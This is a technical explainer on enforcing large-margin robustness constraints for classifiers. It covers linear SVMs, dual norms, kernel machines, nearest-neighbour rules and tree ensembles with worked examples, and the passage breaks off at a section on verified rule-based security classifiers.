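# The large-margin requirement on classifiers, and why it is hard to enforce beyond linear models

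## The requirement and why it is infinitely many constraints

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A training procedure builds the classifier from training points, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. The large-margin requirement is that the classifier must label every training point correctly and give the same label to every input within a fixed distance of that point. If a training point is a picture of a cat, for example, no sufficiently small change to its pixels may turn the prediction into "dog".

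An input is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has d = 3,072. With two classes, +1 and −1, a typical classifier applies a score function g to the input x and predicts the sign of the real number g(x). The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, which for a continuous g are the inputs where g(x) = 0. With more classes, there is one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, therefore define a separate boundary for each pair of classes, as the set of inputs where the two scores are equal. The difference between the two scores then serves as g.

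Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for the size of a change to the input. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change of (3, 4) has size 5 in L2, 4 in L∞ and 7 in L1. These sizes can differ more in high dimensions. Moving all 3,072 values of an image by 8 brightness levels is a change of size 8 in L∞ and about 443 in L2, so a margin means little until its norm is known. The ε-ball around x, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, is round in L2 and a cube in L∞.

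### Two forms of the same condition

Let the training points be x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, each +1 or −1, and let ε be the required margin. In its distance form, the requirement is that every training point lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and at least ε away from it. In its ball form, it is that

yᵢ g(xᵢ + δ) > 0 for every i and every change δ with ‖δ‖ < ε.

The product is positive exactly when the sign of the score agrees with the label.

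If g is continuous, the two forms are equivalent. Suppose the distance form holds, and let z be any input closer than ε to xᵢ. If the score at z were zero or had the wrong sign, the score would reach zero somewhere on the line segment from xᵢ to z. That point would be on the boundary and less than ε from xᵢ, which the distance form rules out. Conversely, if every input closer than ε to xᵢ has a score of the right sign, none of those inputs is on the boundary, so the boundary is at least ε away.

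The two forms can differ at the edge of the ball. Take a single input coordinate with g(x) = x, a training point at 3 and ε = 3. The boundary is at 0, exactly 3 away, so the distance form holds. But if the ball includes its edge, it contains the input 0, where the score is zero rather than positive. Any reduction of ε removes the discrepancy, which is why the literature switches between "<" and "≤" with little comment. Elsayed and colleagues use the strict version, while *SMILE* (Francobaldi, 2026), a doctoral thesis on enforcing formal properties in neural networks, includes the edge.

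*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the margin at x as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label. The equivalence then follows immediately. This definition does not require continuity, so it also covers classifiers whose scores jump, such as networks with heavily rounded weights.

### Margins that are easy to confuse

The input margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the decision boundary, and the margin of a classifier is the smallest input margin over the training points. Many papers also use "margin" for the output margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. One evaluation of the network gives the output margin exactly, but Elsayed and colleagues call the input margin computationally intractable for deep models.

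A large output margin does not imply a large input margin. Multiplying g by 1,000 makes every output margin 1,000 times larger but leaves the boundary where it was. von Berg and colleagues note that the score function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, has the same problem. Rescaling g changes the constant without changing any prediction, so the constant alone need not reflect where the boundary lies. Even with the scale fixed, a network's output margins can be misleading. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes networks in which every training point has an output margin of exactly 1, yet small changes to the inputs can flip their labels. Bounding the input margin this way requires both the output margin and the Lipschitz constant. If the output margin is m and g has Lipschitz constant L, the score cannot reach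 zero at a distance less than m/L, so the input margin is at least m/L.

The requirement also fixes ε in advance, and a classifier either meets it or fails. Much of the older work instead maximizes the margin over all classifiers of a given type. A method that can decide whether any classifier of that type meets the requirement for each fixed ε can also find the largest attainable margin by trying a series of values. If two training points with different labels are a distance D apart, then for any ε above D/2 their midpoint lies inside both balls and would need both labels. No classifier of any type can therefore have a margin above half the smallest such distance.

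The average margin can't replace the minimum, because the average can be large when the minimum is tiny. If nine training points lie at distance 10 from the boundary and one lies at distance 0.01, the average margin is about 9, but the classifier's margin is 0.01. Von Berg and colleagues study the expected input margin over the data distribution, which they call class stability. This average is a sensible choice for their purpose, a theory of how well classifiers perform on new data.

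Finally, the large-margin requirement applies only to training points. Francobaldi calls such properties local, because they are tied to particular data points, and distinguishes them from global properties, which must hold across the whole input space. As Francobaldi notes, only a constant classifier could meet a global version of the requirement on a continuous input space. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary somewhere, and inputs right beside that boundary have neighbours with a different label. Meeting the requirement on the training set therefore doesn't by itself guarantee any distance between a new input and the boundary.

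### A short history

The usual starting point is a 1963 article by Vladimir Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner on their generalized portrait method, though dates and credits vary. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, date the solution for separable classes to 1965, while the encyclopedia entry *Support-vector machine* credits Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1963. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, extended the method to curved boundaries and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Cortes and Vapnik then handled data that no such boundary separates without error by letting points violate their constraints with a penalty, which they called the soft margin. All of this work aimed at accuracy on new data. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) gave a different motive in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which found that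 an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. In the terms used here, an adversarial example is an input inside the ε-ball of a correctly classified point that receives a different label. If that point is in the training set, the adversarial example violates a constraint. More than a decade of attacks and defences followed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists many of them and credits the 2013 paper with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples.

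### Counting the constraints

Training a classifier means choosing its parameters θ, a finite list of numbers that determines the score function g_θ. In a neural network, the list may contain millions of numbers. To label the training set correctly, θ has to satisfy n inequalities, one for each training point. The large-margin requirement imposes one inequality for each pair of a training point and a change δ smaller than ε. The changes form a continuum, so there are uncountably many inequalities even when n = 1.

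A semi-infinite programme is an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, write robust training as such a problem. They start from a familiar objective, the average over the data of the worst loss that any allowed change δ can cause, where the loss is a number measuring how bad a prediction is. The maximum loss over all allowed δ is at most t exactly when the loss is at most t for every allowed δ, so they can replace the condition on the maximum with infinitely many simpler constraints, one for each δ.

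The same step works in reverse, and for the margin it is worth writing out. Including the edge of the ball, all the inequalities that belong to xᵢ hold together exactly when

the minimum of yᵢ g_θ(xᵢ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is positive.

There are now only n constraints, but each contains an optimisation problem, which is to find the worst input in the ball, and the answer changes whenever θ changes. Robey and colleagues point out that for neural networks, the corresponding search for the highest loss is generally non-concave. A method that increases the loss step by step can therefore stop at a local maximum while a worse input exists elsewhere in the ball.

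Francobaldi states the resulting structure in logical terms. Checking a finished classifier means asking whether any input violates the property. Enforcing the property means asking whether there exists a classifier that satisfies it for all inputs. The search for such a classifier therefore involves a complete checking problem for every candidate.

### Why sampling does not settle it

A tested input with output margin m guarantees the label only within radius m/L, where L is the score's Lipschitz constant. Beyond that radius, the Lipschitz bound allows the score to change enough to flip the label. An engineer's natural response, testing many inputs from each ball and training until all are classified correctly, can therefore leave parts of the ball unverified.

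Suppose this radius is ε/2, which is generous. A ball with half the radius has 1/2ᵈ of the volume in any norm, so covering the ε-ball takes at least 2ᵈ tests. That is 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and about 10⁹²⁵ in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. The number of points in a regular grid also grows exponentially with d, since k values per coordinate make kᵈ points.

Random sampling avoids the need for a grid, but in high dimensions it can miss even a wide region of violations. A ball of wrongly labelled inputs with radius just under ε/2 can fit between the training point and the edge of the ε-ball. In two dimensions it would fill nearly a quarter of the area, and a few random draws would probably hit it. In 3,072 dimensions it fills less than one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the volume. If a million random draws find no violation, the violating share of the ball is very probably tiny,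 which is useful to know if the changes to the input are random. But the requirement forbids even one violation, and the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues were expressly non-random.

Because digital images take only finitely many values, the programme for them is strictly speaking no longer semi-infinite, but it still has far too many constraints to check one by one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, stores each colour value in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 options (fewer for values near the ends of the scale), so a single ball contains about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. A machine that had tested a billion billion images per second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

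### Why infinity alone is not the difficulty

Despite these numbers, the requirement is routinely enforced on linear classifiers when the data allow it. A linear classifier has the score function g(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The balls around the training points are the same, and each still contains uncountably many inputs, but a short formula gives the lowest score in a ball. The support vector machine, which grew out of Vapnik's work, relies on this formula.

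*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) stresses that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, though people often see these as a flaw of deep networks. Unlike with a deep network, one can find the worst input for a linear classifier exactly, and so rule it out during training.

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) makes a similar remark about small networks. The infinitely many points of the allowed set cannot be enumerated, but for some loss functions the worst point must be among finitely many candidates, which can be. For neural networks, though, the problem can remain hard even when each ball holds only finitely many inputs, as it does for digital images. The difficulty depends on whether the structure of g makes it possible to find the lowest score in a ball, or at least a reliable lower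 bound on it, without checking every input, and whether this stays possible as training changes g.

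## How linear classifiers reduce the infinite set to one constraint per point

If a training point x with label y moves by δ, the product of its label and a linear classifier's score w·x + b becomes

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

The first term on the right is the value at the centre of the ball, and δ does not affect it. To find the worst input, one only needs the lowest value of y w·δ over all changes of size at most ε. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the label makes no difference, and the lowest value is minus the highest value of w·δ. That highest value grows in proportion to ε. For ε = 1 it is the dual norm of w, with the symbol ‖w‖∗, so for any other ε it is ε‖w‖∗. It follows that

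the minimum of y(w·(x + δ) + b) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗.

The inequalities for x therefore all hold exactly when y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖∗. If the ball excludes its boundary and w is not zero, ≥ can replace >.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses these steps to prove a result from Ben-Tal and colleagues' work on robust optimisation. It also identifies the first step as the one that fails for a nonlinear classifier, because the score at x + δ no longer splits into the score at x and a separate contribution from δ.

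The dual norm depends on how the requirement measures distance. In L∞, every coordinate can move by ε at once. For a point labelled +1, the worst change moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of L∞ is therefore L1. In L1, the coordinates share a total movement of ε, and the score falls most when all of it goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of L1 is L∞. In L2, the worst change points directly against w, and L2 is its own dual. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the worst change for an arbitrary norm. In each case, the worst change depends on the label but not on x, so the same δ is worst for every training point labelled +1, and −δ for every point labelled −1.

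Dividing the constraint by ‖w‖∗ expresses the requirement as a distance, since y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ is the distance from a correctly classified x to the boundary. The input margin, which is hard to compute for a deep network, therefore takes one division for a linear classifier. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used this formula for the distance to look for the plane with the smallest total distance to the points it misclassifies.

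### Removing the scale

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so each boundary corresponds to infinitely many settings of w and b. Worse, setting w = 0 and b = 0 satisfies the constraint y(w·x + b) ≥ ε‖w‖∗, even though the resulting function doesn't classify anything.

Fixing the scale solves both problems. If a classifier with nonzero w meets the constraint, dividing w and b by ε‖w‖∗ turns the right-hand side into 1 and gives the new w a dual norm of exactly 1/ε. Conversely, if y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 and ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1/ε, then ε‖w‖∗ is at most 1 and the original constraint holds. For a fixed ε and a training set with both labels, the large-margin requirement on a linear classifier is therefore

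yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i, and ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1/ε.

These conditions are convex, so every setting on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. For an L∞ margin, they can also be written as linear inequalities. The last condition limits the sum of the absolute weights to at most 1/ε, which becomes 2d + 1 linear inequalities with one helper variable per weight. For 10,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the full requirement is 16,145 linear inequalities.

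To find the largest possible margin instead of a fixed one, one makes ‖w‖∗ as small as the n constraints allow. In L2 the problem is to

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin support vector machine. Minimising half the squared norm gives the same w as minimising the norm, but it makes the problem a quadratic programme, a standard type with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. At the solution, at least one constraint holds with equality, since otherwise w and b could be scaled down further, so the margin is exactly 1/‖w‖. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) describes the resulting classifier as the most robust linear separator.

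Textbook definitions of the margin differ by a factor of two. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Shashua, 2008) first defines the margin as the distance from the boundary to the closest training point, but then gives it as 2/‖w‖, the full width of the empty strip between the two classes.

### Support vectors and the global optimum

Usually only a few training points determine the solution. The standard derivation attaches a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint holds back the objective. Shashua shows that at the optimum

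w = μ₁y₁x₁ + … + μₙyₙxₙ, with μ₁y₁ + … + μₙyₙ = 0,

and that μᵢ is zero for every point with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 1. The points with nonzero multipliers are the support vectors. All of them lie exactly at the margin, and the second equation implies that both classes have at least one. Deleting any other training point leaves the classifier as it was. Shashua puts the typical number of support vectors at around 10% of the training set. The multipliers also solve a second optimisation problem, the dual problem, which uses the training inputs only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ, and kernel machines exploit this to draw curved boundaries.

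Because the problem is convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. If a better setting of w and b exists, every setting on the line segment between it and the current one satisfies the constraints, and the objective starts to fall immediately along that segment. The current setting is therefore not a local optimum. In L2 the solution is also unique, because if two different weight vectors had the same smallest length, their midpoint would satisfy the constraints and be shorter. The support vectors then determine b.

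A search that ends at a global optimum can also show that no linear classifier meets the requirement, which is the case when the smallest possible ‖w‖∗ is above 1/ε. Gradient descent also approaches the maximum-margin separator under suitable conditions, but a quadratic programming solver computes it directly.

### A two-point example

For one training point labelled + at (2, 2) and one labelled − at (0, 0), the constraints are 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b ≥ 1 and −b ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest w that satisfies this is (1/2, 1/2), which forces b = −1. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The two points score exactly 1 and −1, so both are support vectors, each with a multiplier of 1/4.

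The margin of this one boundary is

- 1/‖w‖₂ = √2 in L2,
- 1/‖w‖₁ = 1 in L∞,
- 1/‖w‖∞ = 2 in L1.

No boundary input is closer to the origin than (1, 1) in any of the three norms. Its distance from the origin is √2 in L2, 1 in L∞ and 2 in L1, which matches the values above. Each is half the distance between the two training points in that norm, so no classifier of any type has a larger margin on this data. A required margin of 1.2 is therefore achievable in L2 and L1 but impossible in L∞.

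In L∞ the solution isn't unique. The vertical line x₁ = 1, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, also has an L∞ margin of 1, although its margin is only 1 in L2 and 1 in L1. Here the diagonal line is still the best choice in every norm, but that is an accident of the symmetric data. If the + point moves to (2, 1), each norm has a different best boundary:

| Boundary | L2 margin | L∞ margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
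| 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 (best in L2) | 1.12 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| x₁ = 1 (best in L∞) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 (best in L1) | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Maximizing the margin in one norm can therefore reduce the margin in another. Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) call the Euclidean version, which measures distance in L2, the most popular support vector machine. The L1 norm of w, which is the sum of its absolute weights, can be up to √d times its L2 norm, so an L2 margin of m guarantees an L∞ margin of only m/√d. For a small colour image, √d is about 55. Minimizing the L1 norm of w instead gives the largest L∞ margin, and this problem is a linear programme.

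### When the data rule the margin out

The reduction is exact, but a solution may not exist. Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, derives the largest margin that any linear classifier can have on a given training set. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A linear classifier that labels every + point correctly also assigns + to their entire hull, and the hull comes no closer to the boundary than the closest training point.

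Let p and q be the closest pair of inputs with one in each hull. Every separating boundary crosses the line segment from p to q, so it is within half the segment's length of p or of q. A suitably tilted linear boundary through the midpoint reaches this limit. The largest linear margin is therefore half the distance between the hulls, in whichever norm the requirement uses. If the hulls touch or overlap, no linear classifier separates the classes.

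This limit can be much lower than the cap on every classifier's margin, which is half the distance between the closest training points with different labels. For example, with + points at (−3, 1) and (3, 1) and a − point at (0, 0), the closest + and − points are √10 apart in L2, so the general cap is about 1.58. A nonlinear boundary can reach it. But the hull of the + points is the segment between them, which is 1 away from the − point, so no straight line has a margin above 0.5. Moving the − point to (0, 1) places it on that segment and makes linear separation impossible, even though the − point is still 3 away from either + point.

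### The soft margin

The hard-margin programme returns nothing when the hulls meet. The soft margin of Cortes and Vapnik gives each constraint a slack ξᵢ, an amount by which the point may fall short. In Shashua's notation, the soft-margin machine solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + ν(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A point with zero slack is at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. A slack between 0 and 1 means the point is on the correct side but closer than that, and a slack above 1 means the classifier gets the point wrong. The weight ν sets how heavily slack is penalized relative to the size of w. Shashua remarks that, strictly speaking, one should penalize the number of violations, since it doesn't matter how far a point is on the wrong side. But counting violations would make the problem non-convex, whereas adding up the slacks keeps it convex and solvable in polynomial time.

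The soft-margin machine does not guarantee any particular ε, even on data that a linear classifier can separate. Take the points (2, 2) and (0, 0), in opposite classes. For ν of at least 1/4, the machine returns the hard-margin solution. At ν = 0.1, the optimal w shrinks to (0.2, 0.2), and every b between −1 and 0.2 gives the same objective value. With b = −0.4 the boundary is the same line as before, but b = 0.1 misclassifies the origin. Once there is slack, 1/‖w‖ is also no longer the margin. Here it has risen to about 3.5, although the L2 margin cannot exceed √2 on this data.

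The threshold is 1/4 because the penalty caps each multiplier μᵢ at ν, and the hard-margin solution needs multipliers of 1/4. The cap also limits how far a single mislabelled or outlying point can pull the boundary. This is a good reason to use a soft margin on noisy data, but it concerns accuracy rather than enforcing a distance.

### Regularization as a shared perturbation budget

At the optimum, each slack equals the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)). The soft-margin machine is thus an example of regularization, which means minimizing a loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. The penalty also has an interpretation in terms of perturbed inputs. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that if no linear classifier separates the training data, then minimizing

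c‖w‖∗ + the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) over all i

is equivalent to minimizing the highest total hinge loss that perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ can cause, where ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c. The training points share one budget c. The perturbations can spend all of it on one point or spread it thinly over thousands. The usual machine penalizes the squared L2 norm, which Xu and colleagues say amounts to the same thing after an adjustment of c.

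Moving xᵢ by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖∗‖δᵢ‖, so the whole budget can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖∗. Some perturbation achieves this bound because the data are not separable. For any w and b, at least one point is not on the correct side of the boundary, so its hinge loss is already positive, and using the full budget on that point can raise its loss by exactly c‖w‖∗.

The theorem needs non-separable data for the second half. If the product of label and score is well above 1 at every point, perturbations within a small budget cause no loss, but the regularized objective still includes the penalty c‖w‖∗. On separable data, the regularized objective is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

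The large-margin requirement gives each point a separate ε-ball, so all n points can move by ε at the same time. By the dual-norm reduction, the highest total hinge loss is then

the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗) over all i,

an expression that Faghri and colleagues also give, as an average. The norm of w is now inside each hinge loss. A point contributes nothing once its product of label and score is at least 1 + ε‖w‖∗. The worst perturbation of each point is the same for other losses that fall as this product rises, such as the logistic and exponential losses that *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) covers. In linear regression, too, separate balls do not amount to ordinary regularization. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) finds that the worst-case squared error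 looks at first like ridge regression or the lasso, two standard regularized methods, but has an extra term that multiplies the dual norm by the total absolute error.

For example, suppose a classifier has ‖w‖∗ = 1 and the products of label and score for three training points are 3, 1.2 and 0.4. Their hinge losses are 0, 0 and 0.6. If the points share a perturbation budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation moves only the third point, by 0.5, and the total loss rises to 1.1. If each point can move by 0.5, the losses become 0, 0.3 and 1.1, for a total of 1.4. The third point violates the margin requirement at ε = 0.5 because its distance to the boundary is 0.4.

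Xu and colleagues regard separate balls as too conservative for many purposes. To cover every way of dividing a total movement of c among n points, each point would need a ball of radius c, which allows a total movement of nc. They use this to explain why regularized machines often perform better than machines built for separate balls when the disturbance resembles neutral noise. However, this argument is about accuracy under noise. An adversarial example changes only one input, and that change doesn't count toward a limit shared with the training set, so a regularized machine can be robust in the sense of the theorem and still have training points right beside its boundary.

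The version with separate balls enforces the requirement. For a fixed ε, its objective is convex in w and b, so a solver can find the global minimum. A ball that contains a violation has a worst-case hinge loss of at least 1, so if the total is below 1, no ball contains a violation. If some linear classifier meets the requirement with the edges of the balls included, scaling up its w and b brings the total down to 0. The minimum is 0 when such a classifier exists and at least 1 when none does. In the second case, the minimizer need not have the fewest violations or the largest margin. As Faghri and colleagues point out for averaged losses in general, a classifier can reach a lower total by misclassifying one point and gaining confidence on the others.

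## What kernel machines, trees and nearest neighbours can enforce exactly

Linear support vector machines enforce the large-margin requirement exactly. With a nonlinear kernel, a support vector machine enforces a margin in the kernel's feature space, where distances are not the distances between inputs.

A kernel machine maps each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a feature space, usually of much higher dimension, and separates the mapped training points with a linear boundary. The kernel function k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) gives the inner products that the dual problem needs, so the machine never has to compute Φ(x). The dual-norm reduction applies in the feature space, so the machine can keep every Φ(xᵢ) at least a distance m from the boundary. But an adversarial example is made by changing x, so this guarantee's value depends on how far a change to x can move Φ(x).

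### From a feature-space margin to an input margin

The squared distance between two mapped inputs is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), which Xu and colleagues use to relate robustness in the two spaces. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−β‖x − x′‖²), where the distance is in L2 and β sets how quickly the similarity of two inputs falls as they move apart. Since k(x, x) = 1, an input change of length r moves the mapped point by exactly

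√(2 − 2exp(−βr²)).

If Φ(x) is a distance m from the boundary, the label cannot change until this movement reaches m. Solving for r shows that the input margin is at least

√(−ln(1 − m²/2)/β).

For m = 0.5 and β = 1, this is about 0.37. The formula applies only when m is below √2, which is true for any training set with both labels. Any two mapped inputs are less than √2 apart, and the smallest margin is at most half the distance between two points with different labels, so m is below 0.71. The formula therefore never guarantees more than 0.54/√β, however far apart the classes are.

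The true input margin can be much larger than the formula guarantees. Suppose the inputs have one coordinate, with a + point at 3 and a − point at −3. By symmetry the machine puts its boundary at 0 for every β, so the input margin is 3. The formula guarantees only 0.54 at β = 1, but 2.80 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01 the kernel is so wide that the machine behaves almost like a linear one between the two points.

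The gap arises because the mapped inputs form a curved surface in the feature space, and the boundary point closest to Φ(x) is usually not on that surface. Xu and colleagues overlooked this in an appendix to their paper, where they claimed that, for kernels like the Gaussian, the worst change within an input ball has the same effect as the worst movement within a matching feature-space ball. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, gave a counterexample with w = Φ(x). Every mapped input has length 1, so no change to x can raise w·Φ(x) above its starting value of 1, but an unrestricted movement in the feature space can. They add that the original paper's other results do not depend on the faulty theorem.

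The exact input margin is hard to compute. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of Gaussians centred on the support vectors, with positive and negative weights. The region where the classifier gives a wrong label can curve inward and have separate pieces, so finding its closest point to x is a non-convex problem, and a local search can miss that point.

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) considers a kernel machine that minimizes the average hinge loss plus c‖w‖². It bounds only how much the loss can change when the input moves by at most γ. The bound is √(f(γ)/c), where f(γ) is the largest squared feature-space distance between inputs at most γ apart. A training point with zero hinge loss therefore keeps its label within distance γ if f(γ) is below c. The machine may still leave other training points with positive loss, and the bound does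 not protect those.

### Nearest neighbours reach the largest possible margin

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let D be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. An input less than D/2 from a training point xᵢ is more than D/2 from every training point with another label, so its nearest neighbour shares the label of xᵢ. The rule's margin is therefore at least D/2, and no classifier can exceed that. This holds in every norm, provided the rule and the requirement use the same one.

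The nearest-neighbour rule has an L2 margin of about 1.58 on the + points at (−3, 1) and (3, 1) and the − point at (0, 0), where no linear classifier has a margin above 0.5. The rule needs no optimisation. It reaches the largest possible margin even when the labels are random, so a large margin on the training set is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything useful.

The distance from a new input x to the boundary can also be computed exactly in L2. An input z is closer to training point p than to training point q when ‖z − p‖² < ‖z − q‖². The ‖z‖² terms cancel, leaving a linear inequality in z, so the inputs whose nearest neighbour is p form a convex region. A quadratic programme finds the point of that region closest to x. Solving one programme for each training point whose label differs from the one predicted for x, and taking the smallest distance, gives the exact distance to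 the boundary. This method is much harder to apply to a vote among several neighbours, because each possible set of voters has its own region, and there are about 8 × 10¹² possible sets of five voters among 1,000 training points.

### Single trees and boosted stumps

A decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, such as whether x₃ ≤ 10, until it reaches a leaf that carries a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest change that moves x into that box leaves alone each coordinate already within the box's range and moves every other coordinate just far enough to enter it. The norm of this change is the distance to the leaf, and the input margin is the smallest distance to a leaf with a different label. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that checking the margin takes time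 proportional to the number of nodes times the number of coordinates, for any Lp norm (the family that includes L1, L2 and L∞).

Practitioners usually combine many trees. Boosting adds them one at a time during training, and the score is the sum of their outputs. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found an exact way to compute the lowest score in the ball for stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump depends on one coordinate, and in L∞ each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The lowest score is therefore the sum of the lowest contributions from each coordinate. Along one coordinate the score is a step function, so it is enough to check each step within reach. For T stumps, the calculation takes O(T log T) time.

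Andriushchenko and Hein also use the calculation in training. When they add a stump, they choose its threshold and two output values to minimize the exact worst-case loss, keeping the earlier stumps fixed. On a breast-cancer dataset with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, this reduced the robust test error, the share of test points that are misclassified or have an adversarial example, from 98.5% to 10.9%. The ordinary test error rose from 2.9% to 5.1%. On the cod-rna dataset, with ε = 0.025, the robust error fell from 42.8% to 22.6%, while the ordinary error rose from 4.7% to 11.2%. These robust errors are exact values rather than estimates from a search. The results show that an exact training step does not make the required margin attainable for every point.

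### Ensembles of deeper trees

With deeper trees, the ensemble's output no longer splits into a separate term for each coordinate. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. A fast method that works for every tree ensemble would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

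Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause mentions three variables. For a formula with t clauses, they build one tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and −t if it fails. The total score is t if all clauses hold and at most −1 if any fails, so finding an input with a positive score solves the formula. Finding such an input is hard even though the ensemble's score is constant on each of finitely many boxes.

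An exact check is still possible for small ensembles. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method either finds the nearest adversarial example or proves that none exists, but Andriushchenko and Hein note that it does not scale to large ensembles.

They instead add up the lowest output that each tree can give within the ball. This sum is a lower bound on the ensemble's output, and it may be too low because different trees may reach their lowest outputs at different inputs. The bound is much tighter for ensembles trained on it. For classifying handwritten 2s and 6s at ε = 0.3, ordinary boosted trees had an exact robust error of 89.6%, and the method gave an upper bound of 100%. For trees trained to minimize the worst-case loss under this bound, the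 figures were 3.8% and 4.1%.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues restrict the ensemble so that the trees cannot interfere with one another. In their example, three trees split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17 and decide by majority vote. At a feature value of 11, lowering the value by 2 makes one tree vote wrongly and raising it by 2 makes another vote wrongly, but no single change does both. The ensemble is therefore safe even though two of its three trees are not, and checking the trees one by one would not show that it is safe.

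For a radius of ε, they therefore require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2ε apart. No feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees change different features and can be added together. To check a point, one finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these by size and tests whether the attacks on a majority of trees fit within the radius when combined. Their training algorithm grows an ordinary ensemble and then prunes it until it satisfies the condition, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

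For boosted trees, the same restriction is enough to make the check efficient only in L∞. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves that the check remains NP-hard in other norms. In those norms, the changes to different features share a limit on their total size, so an attacker has to choose between small changes that shift the score slightly and larger ones that shift it more. This is like packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, which is a standard hard problem. The paper does give an algorithm for the check that is fast in practice.

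### Adding one violated constraint at a time

An exact check can also guide training. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues train classifiers made of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. For one task, detecting web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on a visitor's computer, they require that running more background threads never makes a page look less suspicious.

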